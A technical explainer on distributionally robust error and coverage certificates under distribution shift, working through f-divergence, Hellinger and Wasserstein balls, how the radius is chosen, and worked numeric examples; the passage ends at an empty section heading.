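# Distributionally robust certificates and the choice of radius: guarantees under distribution shift and how much shift they tolerate

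## What does a statistical certificate promise, and for which data?

A statistical certificate is a proved upper bound on a machine-learning model's error rate, computed from a finite set of labelled test cases. It holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions. Some certificates instead give a lower bound on coverage, the share of cases in which a set of candidate answers contains the correct one. The most important assumption in the standard proofs is that future cases follow the same probability distribution as the test cases. This assumption often fails in practice because populations change and operators deploy models where nobody collected test data.

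A distributionally robust certificate weakens this assumption by holding for every distribution within a chosen distance, called the radius, of the distribution that produced the test data. Researchers in statistics, operations research and machine learning have worked out how to compute such bounds for several definitions of distance. Choosing the radius is harder, because it amounts to claiming how far future data will depart from past data. It is an open question whether this choice removes the assumption about deployment or only replaces it with an assumption about the radius.

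### A bound from 10,000 test cases

The test cases come from the source distribution P, and the cases the model handles in actual use come from the deployment distribution Q. Each case consists of an input and its correct answer. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction. The simplest, 0–1 loss, equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average over a distribution is the error rate. The test cases are an independent sample if each comes from P and none carries information about the others. Ten thousand frames cut from a hundred videos are not an independent sample, because errors cluster within a video, and a bound that treats the frames as independent will usually be too low.

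Now take a model that makes 100 errors on 10,000 independent test cases. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate under P could be higher if the sample happened to be a lucky one. The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, allows for that luck. It is, in the definition that *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses, the largest error rate consistent with the number of errors observed. To find it, pick a candidate error rate u and compute the probability that a model with that rate would make 100 errors or fewer in 10,000 cases. Then raise u until this probability falls to 5%:

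Σ (k = 0 to 100) C(10,000, k) · u^k · (1 − u)^(10,000 − k) = 0.05

The solution is u ≈ 1.18%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. A simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives 2.22% for the same sample.

The theorem assumes little beyond independence. In the version from Langford's 2005 tutorial, restated in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021), the bound holds for any distribution and any classifier, provided nobody used the test set to train or select the classifier.

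The 95% is a probability over the draw of the sample, which is how *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) states the guarantee. If many evaluators each drew their own 10,000 cases from P and computed the bound, at least 95% of them would get a number at or above the true error rate under P. This probability does not cover deployment, so the result does not mean there is a 95% chance that the error in use stays below 1.18%.

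Suppose the operator requires a deployment error of at most 5%. The model meets this requirement under P by a wide margin, since the sample could have contained about 460 errors before the bound exceeded 5%. If Q equals P, the bound also applies in deployment, and no further analysis is needed.

### When deployment data come from another distribution

Suppose the model reads scanned forms. Of the source cases, 2% are handwritten, and the model misreads half of those and none of the printed ones, so its error rate is 1%. The operator installs the model in an office where 20% of the forms are handwritten. The deployment error is 10%, twice the permitted level. The certificate is still correct, because it bounded the error under P and that error has not changed. Collecting more source data, with 10,000 errors in a million cases, would tighten the bound to about 1.02%, but the deployment error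 would still be 10%.

In this example only the mix of inputs has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. A conditional shift changes the correct answers for given inputs, as when the office adopts a new rule for filling in a field but the forms look the same. Both kinds of shift are common. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions recommender systems that learn from users in the United States and then serve countries with different preferences, and image classifiers that learn from photographs and are then given paintings.

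Recent certificates for language-model judges state their scope unusually explicitly. A judge here is a language model that reads a prompt and another model's response and classifies the pair as safe or unsafe, so that a developer can block or escalate the response. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rates of such judges with PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Unlike the Clopper–Pearson bound, which needs test cases that played no part in training, a PAC-Bayes bound allows training and certification on the same data, but it adds a penalty for the complexity of what the model learned. Lamb and colleagues train a small add-on to a frozen safety model, compress it, and measure its complexity as the number of bits in the compressed file. The penalty grows with that number divided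 by the number of labelled examples.

The penalty makes certificates vacuous for the standard type of add-on. On BeaverTails, the largest of the four benchmarks with 300,567 labelled examples, these files range from 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and the certificate guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. The most compressed type gives much tighter certificates. For five judges on BeaverTails, they range from 16.9% to 22.6%, slightly above the error rates of 16.2% to 21.3% measured for the same judges on separate test cases. On Egida, which has only 792 examples, the certificates range from 36.0% to 39.5% and the measured errors from 14.3% to 20.4%. All the certificates hold at 95% confidence.

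Each of these numbers applies to one source distribution. Lamb and colleagues specify it by a fixed distribution of prompts and a fixed generator, including the generator's weights, system prompt and decoding procedure (the rule for choosing each next word). Changing any of these produces a different distribution, and the certificate no longer applies. A certificate can still cover difficult content. Egida consists of jailbreak attempts, and its certificates cover such attempts as long as deployment has the same mix of them.

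The condition is strict. Ten open-weight models generated the responses in Egida, and a certificate for that mixture does not carry over to any one of the ten. Alpaca-7B generated the responses in BeaverTails, so if an operator uses the certified judge on another model's responses, the certificate still covers only Alpaca-7B's. The certificates closely match measured errors, but the test cases came from the same benchmarks, so the match does not show that the certificates hold under shift. Lamb and colleagues leave distribution shift outside their scope and propose recomputation, which for a fixed judge takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. This is sound once the operator has such a sample, but it makes the deployment distribution the new source distribution. What anyone can guarantee before then remains an open question.

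### Ambiguity sets and the radius

Any guarantee made beforehand must specify the distributions it covers. These distributions form the ambiguity set, and a robust certificate bounds the largest error rate under any distribution in the set. The bound therefore applies to Q if Q belongs to the set.

The idea comes from decision-making under uncertainty. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and the variance of demand. Early ambiguity sets followed that pattern and admitted every distribution with given moments. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, however, so these sets contain implausible members that ample data would rule out. In the 2010s researchers turned to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, which have a size that the user can adjust.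 Such a neighbourhood is a ball:

{Q : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ}

Here D is a measure of distance between distributions, and the radius ρ is the largest distance from P that the set allows. For Wasserstein distance, defined below, r replaces ρ. Since P is unknown, many authors centre the set on the sample instead, and the radius must then also account for sampling error.

At radius zero, the ball contains only its centre, and the robust certificate reduces to the ordinary one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) observes that a Wasserstein ball with a large enough radius includes distributions that put all their probability on a single case. If the model errs on even one possible case, the worst-case error is then 100%. Useful radii lie between these extremes. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (Wang and Wang, 2022) notes that a ball that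 is too small may leave out the true distribution, in which case the bound need not hold. If the ball is too large, the bound is far above the true error.

### Four ways to measure distance

The size of a shift depends on the yardstick. Two families of yardstick dominate the literature.

An f-divergence starts from the density ratio dQ/dP, which records how many times as often a case turns up under Q as under P. If the share of handwritten forms rises from 2% to 4%, the ratio is 2 for a handwritten form and about 0.98 for a printed one. The divergence averages a function f of this ratio over the source distribution:

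D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(dQ/dP) ], or, for finitely many outcomes, Σ pᵢ · f(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The function f must be convex with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. Three choices of f are common. The example for each has two outcomes, "wrong" and "right", and an error rate that doubles from 1% under P to 2% under Q.

- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has f(t) = t ln t, which gives Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). In the example this is 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.0139 − 0.0100, or about 0.0039.
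- Chi-squared divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)², which gives Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. In the example this is 0.01²/0.01 + 0.01²/0.99, or about 0.0101. Squaring makes it sensitive to cases that are rare under P and much more frequent under Q.
- Total variation has f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which gives ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|. In the example this is ½ · (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event.

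These numbers are not comparable across divergences, and sometimes not even across papers that use the same divergence. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) defines chi-squared divergence as above. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) derives it from a more general family that makes it half as large, and *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2026) omits the factor ½ from total variation. A radius of 0.02 in one paper can therefore describe the same ball as 0.01 in another. KL and chi-squared divergence also depend on the order of the two distributions. Swapping P and Q in the example changes the KL divergence from 0.0039 to 0.0031.

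KL and chi-squared divergence are also infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to cases that have none under P, for instance a form layout that did not exist when the test data were collected. No finite radius covers that. *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) points to this property when it compares divergence balls with Wasserstein balls. (Total variation never exceeds 1, even for distributions with no cases in common.)

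Wasserstein distance treats probability as mass that someone has to move. It is the least average distance that the mass must travel to turn P into Q:

W(P, Q) = min over π of E_π[ d(Z, Z′) ]

Here π ranges over all transport plans, that is, joint distributions that pair a case Z from P with a case Z′ from Q, and d is a distance between individual cases. If "right" and "wrong" are one unit apart in the two-outcome example, a hundredth of the mass has to move one unit, so W = 0.01. For the forms, 2% of the mass has to move from "printed" to "handwritten", so W is 0.02 times the distance the analyst sets between a printed and a handwritten form. A new layout poses no formal difficulty, since it lies at some finite distance from the old ones. However, the analyst must choose d before the radius means anything.

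### What a summary does to a divergence

The data-processing inequality connects a distribution over complex data, such as scanned documents, to a single number, such as an error rate. It means that summarising the data cannot increase an f-divergence. If the same procedure, randomised or not, simplifies each case, the distributions of the summaries under P and Q are at most as far apart as P and Q themselves. *Uncertainty and entropies of classical channels* (2025) proves this for distributions over finitely many outcomes. The coarsest useful summary keeps only whether a case falls in some set A, and *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* (2026) uses this reduction to derive its bounds.

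For example, suppose the handwritten share of the forms rises from 2% to 4% and nothing else about them changes. The model still misreads half of the handwritten forms, so its error rate rises from 1% to 2%.

| Divergence | Between the mixes of forms (2% and 4% handwritten) | Between the error rates (1% and 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.0079 | 0.0039 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0204 | 0.0101 |
| Total variation | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |

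Every entry roughly halves, because knowing only whether the model erred discards the information that the correctly read forms also changed in composition.

For certificates, let A be the set of cases on which the model errs. If Q lies within an f-divergence ball of radius ρ around P, then the divergence between the model's error rates under Q and P, treated as two-outcome distributions, is also at most ρ. The worst-case error rate can therefore be found by searching over one number instead of all distributions of documents, which is why the worst-case formulas for these balls are short. The converse does not hold. The model can have equal error rates under P and Q even when the distributions are far apart, and a small divergence between two summaries, such as the shares of handwritten forms, does not bound the divergence between the full distributions.

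Wasserstein distance lacks this property. Two scans that differ by a speck of dust may be only a thousandth of a unit apart, yet the model may read one correctly and misread the other. When each scan is summarized only by whether the model read it right or wrong, the two are a full unit apart.

### Fixing the radius or fixing the error

An analyst with a distance in hand can report either of two things. One is the bound at a fixed radius: choose ρ, compute the largest error rate in the ball, and compare it with 5%. The other is the radius at which the bound fails: start from the 5% limit and find the smallest shift that takes the error rate there. That smallest shift is the tolerance. Yu and colleagues note that the objective and the constraint trade places between the two. For KL divergence they give the second quantity as

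inf { KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[loss] ≥ t }

where t is the limit on the average loss, here 5%.

Under a total variation radius of ρ, the error rate can rise by at most ρ, so the robust bound is the original bound of 1.18% plus ρ. The robust bound is 3.18% at a radius of 0.02 and reaches the 5% limit at a radius of 0.0382.

A bound at a fixed radius is useful to someone who has grounds for believing that Q lies within that radius. To compute a tolerance, the user sets a limit on the error, without choosing a radius in advance. Yu and colleagues consider the tolerance more intuitive, since engineers can more readily judge how much error is acceptable than how large a divergence to expect. The user must still decide whether the actual shift will be smaller than the tolerance.

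Source data alone cannot settle that decision. A claim is untestable from source data when it can be true or false without any change in the distribution of the source data. Suppose two offices both start from the test set of 10,000 forms, but the share of handwritten forms in deployment stays at 2% in the first office and rises to 20% in the second. Since P is the same in both, any given test set is as probable in one office as in the other, and no calculation on the test set, however large, can distinguish them. The claim "Q lies within ρ of P" is therefore untestable for any radius small enough to exclude the second office. Source data can test the claim "the error rate under P is at most 1.18%", because a higher error rate would make a sample with 100 errors less probable. What data from deployment can reveal, labelled or not, depends on the kind of shift.

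## How is the worst case over an f-divergence ball computed?

Once an analyst has picked an f-divergence and a radius, they can find the worst-case error rate by searching over one number. For other losses, they find the worst case by minimising a function of one or two variables.

### Error rates

Let p be the model's error rate under P and q its error rate under Q. By the data-processing inequality, no distribution in the ball can have an error rate above the largest q that satisfies

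p · f(q/p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ

Some distribution in the ball also reaches this limit. Multiplying the probability under P of every case the model gets wrong by q/p, and of every case it gets right by (1 − q)/(1 − p), gives a distribution with error rate q. Since the density ratio takes only these two values, the divergence of the new distribution from P equals the left-hand side above, so the new distribution lies in the ball. Errors have a larger total share than under P, but their proportions relative to each other are unchanged.

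For chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², the left-hand side is (q − p)²/p + (q − p)²/(1 − p), which simplifies to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to ρ and solving for q gives

q = p + √(ρ · p(1 − p))

or 100% if the formula exceeds that. At p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the worst-case error is 0.01 + √0.00099, or about 4.1%. The worst distribution makes each error about four times as frequent and each success about 3% rarer.

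Because the worst-case q rises with p, the analyst can replace the observed 1% with its 95% upper bound of 1.18% and get a robust certificate of 4.6% at the same confidence, which meets the 5% requirement. For KL divergence the equation has no closed-form solution, but solving it by bisection gives a certificate of 8.6% at radius 0.1. For total variation, the certificate at that radius is 11.2%. Both are well above 5%, so whether a radius of 0.1 meets the requirement depends on the divergence.

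The bound can also be much higher than the error that a real shift causes. In the office where the share of handwritten forms rises from 2% to 20%, the chi-squared divergence between the two mixes is 1.65. With that radius and p = 1%, the formula gives 13.8%, while the actual error is 10%, because part of the divergence comes from handwritten forms that the model reads correctly.

### Losses with more than two values

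A misread payment amount may cost more than a misspelled street name. For such graded losses the two-outcome argument no longer suffices. With KL divergence, the derivation starts from a formula that Kuhn and colleagues credit to Donsker and Varadhan (1983). It implies, for any bounded function g of a case,

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(g)]

Choose a number λ > 0, set g = loss/λ and multiply through by λ. Inside the ball KL(Q‖P) is at most ρ, so

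E_Q[loss] ≤ λρ + λ log E_P[exp(loss/λ)]

The right-hand side does not depend on Q. Every λ gives a valid bound for the whole ball, and the best bound is the smallest:

inf over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P[exp(loss/λ)] }

Mathematicians call this the dual problem. It replaces a maximisation over distributions with a minimisation over one number.

To see that the bound is not too high, consider the exponential tilt of P, which reweights each case by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss:

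dQ_λ/dP = exp(loss/λ) / E_P[exp(loss/λ)]

Taking the logarithm of this ratio and averaging over Q_λ gives KL(Q_λ‖P) = E_{Q_λ}[loss]/λ − log E_P[exp(loss/λ)], so the Donsker–Varadhan inequality holds with equality at Q_λ. If λ also makes KL(Q_λ‖P) equal to ρ, the second inequality becomes an equality too, and the mean loss under Q_λ equals the bound. As λ decreases, the weights go from nearly even to concentrated on the cases with the highest loss. Once the ball is large enough to contain a distribution made up only of maximum-loss cases, the worst case is that maximum. For a model with a 1% error rate, this happens at a KL radius of ln 100, about 4.6.

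At p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the best λ is about 0.46 and the bound is 8.1%, matching the two-outcome equation. The tilt weights an error 8.7 times as heavily as a success. With the same λ, a mistake with a loss of ½ would be weighted 2.9 times as heavily as a success.

*Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) applies the same dual to a weighted sample, which requires only the model's loss at each sample point. In some problems the tilted distribution has a familiar form. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the source is Gaussian and the loss is linear, tilting moves the mean and leaves the spread unchanged. The worst-case mean loss then exceeds the mean loss under the source by √(2ρ) standard deviations, or 0.45 standard deviations at ρ = 0.1. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H₂ Synthesis* (2026) studies controller design with Gaussian disturbances and a quadratic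 cost, where the worst-case distribution is also Gaussian, with the same mean and a larger covariance.

Unbounded losses can defeat the KL bound. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the worst case is finite only if the average of exp(loss/λ) is finite for some λ. A repair cost whose tail falls off as a power of its size fails this test, and its worst-case mean is infinite at every positive radius. Chi-squared divergence is more forgiving, because it requires only a finite variance. A dual formula in Kuhn and colleagues' survey implies

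E_Q[loss] ≤ E_P[loss] + √(ρ · Var_P(loss))

Equality holds as long as the required reweighting gives no case a negative probability. For 0–1 loss the variance is p(1 − p), which gives the earlier formula.

For an arbitrary f, Duchi and Namkoong restate a general dual due to Shapiro:

inf over λ ≥ 0 and η of { E_P[λ f*((loss − η)/λ)] + λρ + η }, where f*(s) = sup over t of { st − f(t) }

In the dual, λ is the multiplier for the radius constraint and η is the multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Duchi and Namkoong use the dual to train models rather than to certify finished ones, and they find that protection against large shifts requires more data. The worst case depends on rare, high losses, and a sample contains few of them. If f grows like t^k with k > 1, the trained model's excess worst-case loss shrinks with sample size n like n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to logarithmic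 factors, where k* = k/(k − 1). For k = 2 this is the usual n^(−1/2) rate. For k = 1.5, which allows larger shifts at the same radius, the rate is n^(−1/3), so a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times the data instead of a hundred times.

### A cap on the density ratio

A divergence limits an average over all cases. An analyst can instead limit each case separately by requiring dQ/dP ≤ Γ, so that no kind of case becomes more than Γ times as frequent as in the source. The worst distribution under this cap gives weight Γ to the fraction 1/Γ of source cases with the highest losses, which brings the total probability to one, and gives the rest weight zero. The worst-case mean loss is therefore the mean loss over that fraction.

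Finance has long used this quantity under the name conditional value at risk. Its formula also involves a one-dimensional search:

inf over η of { η + Γ · E_P[max(loss − η, 0)] }

The best η is the loss at the boundary of the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) uses 1/(1 − α) in place of Γ, where α is a confidence level, and gives the equivalent form as a maximum over reweightings of the sample.

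For an error rate p, the worst case is Γp, up to 100%. With Γ = 4 and p = 1%, the worst quarter of the cases contains all the errors, so its error rate is 4%. In the office with 20% handwritten forms, handwritten forms are ten times as frequent as in the source, and printed forms are 0.82 times as frequent. With the cap Γ = 10, the worst-case error rate is 10%. This equals the actual error rate in the office because all of this model's errors are on handwritten forms.

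Duchi and Namkoong describe the same set in terms of subpopulations. A distribution Q satisfies the cap Γ if and only if P is a mixture in which Q has weight at least 1/Γ. A bound with Γ = 10 therefore covers every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the source, including groups that nobody has identified or labelled. An analyst may well have a view on how small a group could come to dominate deployment, but is less likely to have one on a KL radius. Duchi and Namkoong note that other f-divergence worst cases are mixtures of conditional values at risk at different group sizes, but find it hard to translate a given radius into a group size.

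### The Hellinger certificate for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, apply the f-divergence approach to large neural networks while treating each network as a black box. They measure shift by the Hellinger distance, which for finitely many outcomes is

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The Hellinger distance ranges from 0, when the distributions agree, to 1, when they have no cases in common. Its square is the f-divergence with f(t) = ½(√t − 1)².

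The certificate needs four inputs: the mean loss m and the variance v under P, the largest possible loss M, and the radius ρ. The mean loss under any Q within Hellinger distance ρ is then at most

m + 2C√v + ρ²(2 − ρ²) · [M − m − v/(M − m)], with C = (1 − ρ²) · √(ρ²(2 − ρ²))

The proof represents each distribution by the square root of its density, which is a vector of length one. The cosine of the angle between the vectors for P and Q is 1 − H². Weber and colleagues add a third vector, the loss multiplied by the square root of P's density, and collect the inner products of all three in a matrix. The determinant of such a matrix cannot be negative, which limits how large the mean loss under Q can be. The argument requires only that the loss is bounded, not that it is smooth, and it uses no weights or gradients.

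For 0–1 loss the bound becomes

p + 2C√(p(1 − p)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2p)

and applies for ρ² ≤ 1 − √p. This equals the answer from the two-outcome search, so for error rates the certificate is as tight as the ball allows. At ρ = 0.1 it is 5.7% for p = 1% and 6.1% for p = 1.18%.

For finite samples, Weber and colleagues replace the mean and variance with estimates and add margins for sampling error. The printed formula seems to be missing the margin for the mean. At radius zero it returns the observed error rate, which lies below the true rate in about half of all samples. For 0–1 loss, the analyst can avoid the problem by inserting the Clopper–Pearson bound, as above.

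Weber and colleagues computed certificates at 99% confidence for an EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet (1,000 classes) and a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes). They also certified two language models, BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. By their account, these were the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind at ImageNet's scale. To compare certificates with actual errors, they generated 100,000 shifted class distributions on CIFAR-10 and Yelp by thinning out classes, removing them or adding unseen ones. The actual errors stayed clearly within the certified limits. Randomly chosen shifts are seldom the worst ones, and the ball also contains many shifts other than changes in class frequency.

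Their experiment on Colored MNIST came much closer to the bound. In the source data, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, and the classifier has to tell the two groups apart. It learns to go by colour, so it makes no errors on the source and fails when the colours are swapped. Weber and colleagues then mixed colour-swapped digits into the source. When swapped digits make up 10% of the mixture, its Hellinger distance from the source is 0.23, and the formula with p = 0 gives a bound of exactly 10%. A classifier that misreads every swapped digit also has a 10% error rate, so the certificate is tight here and the shift is about as harmful as any shift of its size can be.

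Weber and colleagues also compared their Hellinger certificate with two based on Wasserstein distance, from Sinha and colleagues (2018) and Cranko and colleagues (2021). Those two require a bound on how fast the model, or its gradient, can change as the input moves, which for large networks is very loose or takes too much computation. The comparison therefore used small networks and synthetic data from a mixture of Gaussians, shifted by a fixed vector. The certificate from Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and both Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks became wider or deeper. The Hellinger certificate barely changed, since it depends on the network only through the mean and variance of the loss.

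Gaussian data favor the Hellinger certificate. A Gaussian displaced by one standard deviation still overlaps heavily with the original, and their Hellinger distance is 0.34. If the data lay on separate points instead, a tiny displacement could leave no overlap. The Hellinger distance would then be 1, which is too large for any useful bound, while the Wasserstein distance would remain tiny.

### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

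The two-outcome search also works for coverage, the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the correct one. Conformal prediction builds such a set from a model's output. The analyst defines a score that is high when an answer fits an input poorly, such as the distance between the answer and the model's prediction. The analyst then scores the correct answers on calibration cases that the model has not been trained on, and finds the threshold below which about 95% of these scores lie. For a new input, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information, coverage is at least 95%.

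Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, extend this guarantee to every distribution in an f-divergence ball. For a given threshold, a correct answer's score either falls at or below it or exceeds it. Suppose the first event has probability β under P. Its smallest possible probability in the ball is

g(β) = the smallest z with β · f(z/β) + (1 − β) · f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ

To keep 95% coverage throughout the ball, the analyst needs the β at which g(β) = 0.95. By Proposition 1 of the paper, the largest 95% quantile of the score over the ball equals the source's quantile at the higher level β. This level depends on f, ρ and the desired coverage, but not on the distribution of the scores. The only change to ordinary conformal prediction is thus a higher threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger. By the data-processing inequality, the guarantee covers every Q within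 ρ of P, as well as any more distant Q whose scores have shifted by no more than ρ.

With f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the formula is g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)), or zero if that is negative. For ρ = 0.05 and 95% coverage, solving β − √(0.1 · β(1 − β)) = 0.95 gives β ≈ 0.9865, so the threshold moves from the 95% quantile to roughly the 98.65% quantile. Cauchois and colleagues pair this formula with f(t) = (t − 1)², but the factor 2ρ belongs to the version with ½, which they use when they first define chi-squared divergence. For (t − 1)² the factor would be ρ and the level 98.07%. Using their printed function and formula together therefore gives sets that are safe but larger than necessary.

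Theorem 1 of the paper also accounts for a finite calibration set and a wrong radius. Let n be the number of calibration cases, ρ the radius used to set the threshold, and ρ* the true divergence of the deployment scores from the source scores. Coverage is at least g*(k/(n + 1)), where k is n times the raised level, rounded up, and g* is the function g computed with ρ* instead of ρ. For 10,000 calibration cases and f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the following table gives the results of the theorem and of the same reasoning applied to an ordinary threshold.

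| True shift ρ* | Guaranteed coverage, ordinary 95% threshold | Guaranteed coverage, threshold raised for ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| 0.2 | 81.2% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 87.1% |

The 95.0% entry for the raised threshold is 94.98% before rounding, and a small sample-size correction in the paper makes up the difference. The guarantee drops by 1.5 percentage points if the true shift is twice the chosen radius and by about 8 if it is ten times the radius, so underestimating the shift weakens this certificate gradually. The table cannot show which row applies. Cauchois and colleagues estimate a suitable ρ from variation within the calibration data.

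Their theory covers functions f that grow faster than linearly, which leaves out total variation. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the method to safe planning, gives the total-variation counterpart as g(β) = max(0, β − r), where r is the radius.

### Cases that the source never produces

KL and chi-squared balls exclude every Q that includes cases with zero probability under P, because their functions f grow faster than linearly. Suppose a form layout has a probability of one in a million under P and makes up 1% of deployment cases. It adds about 0.01²/0.000001 = 100 to the chi-squared divergence but only about 0.09 to the KL divergence. Both contributions grow without limit as the layout's probability under P approaches zero.

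The resulting certificate can be misleading, as it is for the Colored MNIST classifier. The classifier makes no errors on the source, so the formula p + √(ρ · p(1 − p)) gives a worst-case error of zero at every radius. The calculation is correct, because reweighting correctly classified digits can't produce an error. But the classifier fails on digits in the swapped colour, which have probability zero under the source, so no reweighting can include them.

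Total variation and Hellinger balls can contain distributions with some new cases, meaning cases that P never produces. At a radius of 0.1, up to 10% of deployment cases can be new under total variation, and up to 2% under Hellinger distance. The worst-case calculation has to count all of these as errors, since the source contains no information about them. If a new layout accounts for 30% of an office's forms, the total variation radius must be at least 0.3 and the robust bound exceeds 30%, even if the model reads the new layout perfectly. Kuhn and colleagues report that most work on total variation balls uses a restricted ball, which contains only distributions that put no probability on cases outside the source.

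For continuous data, the problem already arises when the analyst centres the ball on the sample instead of P. Weber and colleagues note that any continuous distribution, including the true P, has a Hellinger distance of 1 from a finite sample, so a ball around the sample with radius below 1 excludes P. They therefore centre the ball on P and account for sampling error separately.

An f-divergence compares the probabilities of cases and ignores how similar the cases are. If the new office's scanner adds a faint line to every page, and no source scan has that line, the divergence is as large as it would be if the office scanned photographs instead of forms.

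## What does a Wasserstein ball protect against that a divergence ball does not?

A Wasserstein ball protects against shifts to new inputs that are close to old ones. Suppose a scanner adds a faint line to every page, and no clean page has such a line. No KL or chi-squared ball around the clean distribution contains the marked one, because the marked pages have probability zero under the clean distribution. But if the line moves each page by 0.003 units, pairing every clean page with its marked version gives an average distance of 0.003, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most 0.003.

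A Wasserstein ball includes distributions that move the source cases to new values, while a KL or chi-squared ball only reweights the existing cases. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, write that the Wasserstein ball gives robustness to unseen data "in a sense". The qualification is needed because a small ball allows only a small share of the cases to move far.

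### A bound from the slope of the loss

A loss has Lipschitz constant L if moving a case by a distance d changes its loss by at most L · d. Let π be the cheapest transport plan between P and Q, which pairs a source case Z with a deployment case Z′. Then

E_Q[loss] − E_P[loss] = E_π[loss(Z′) − loss(Z)] ≤ L · E_π[d(Z, Z′)] = L · W(P, Q)

For every Q in a ball of radius r, it follows that

E_Q[loss] ≤ E_P[loss] + L · r

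With a mean loss of 0.02, L = 2 and r = 0.01, the bound is 0.04. L must be at least as large as the loss's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including regions without data. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, object that L becomes extremely large for deep networks. The same problem loosened the Wasserstein certificates in Weber and colleagues' comparison.

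For small radii, the slope at the data can replace the steepest slope. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, use Wasserstein distances of higher order. The order-2 distance, for example, is the root mean square of the distance moved instead of the average. For order 2, they show that the worst-case loss is

E_P[loss] + r · √(E_P[‖gradient of the loss‖²]) + a remainder that shrinks faster than r

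The gradient is taken with respect to the input, and ordinary training software computes it with little compute. But the formula does not bound the remainder, so it estimates the worst case at small radii without certifying it.

### Replacing each case by its worst nearby version

A sharper bound comes from asking, case by case, how much damage a move could do for its price. Let c(z′, z) be the cost of moving a case from z to z′, and let γ ≥ 0 be a penalty per unit of cost. Sinha and colleagues define the surrogate loss

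φ_γ(z) = sup over z′ of { loss(z′) − γ · c(z′, z) }

This is the loss at the worst nearby version of z, minus the penalty for getting there. By definition, loss(z′) ≤ φ_γ(z) + γ · c(z′, z) for every pair. Averaging over a transport plan whose mean cost is at most r gives E_Q[loss] ≤ γr + E_P[φ_γ(Z)], whatever the value of γ. For continuous losses and costs, the best γ makes the bound exact:

sup over Q in the ball of E_Q[loss] = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γr + E_P[φ_γ(Z)] }

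If the transport cost is the distance and γ = L, moving a point never raises the loss by more than the penalty. The surrogate then equals the original loss, and the formula gives the Lipschitz bound. A smaller γ can give a tighter bound when the loss is steep in only a few places.

The hard part is finding the worst version of an image among all possible images. Sinha and colleagues use the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, so their radius limits an average squared distance. If the slope of the loss changes smoothly and γ is large enough, the function being maximized has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. A large γ corresponds to a small radius, so the method is exact only for small shifts. For networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose response has a kink, the search is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known. Sinha and colleagues therefore use smooth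 components.

Their certificate adds a term for sampling error. Because the same data trained the model, this term has to hold for all parameter settings of the network at once. It grows with the complexity of the network, and they warn that the bound may be too large for security-critical use. Their plots of the certificate on synthetic data and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, leave the term out. For the MNIST network, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. The plotted curves therefore only approximate a certificate. A separate test set avoids most of the difficulty with sampling error. If the model is finished, the loss is between 0 and 1, and γ is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality adds only 1.22 percentage points for 10,000 cases at 95% confidence.

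### Error rates jump at the decision boundary

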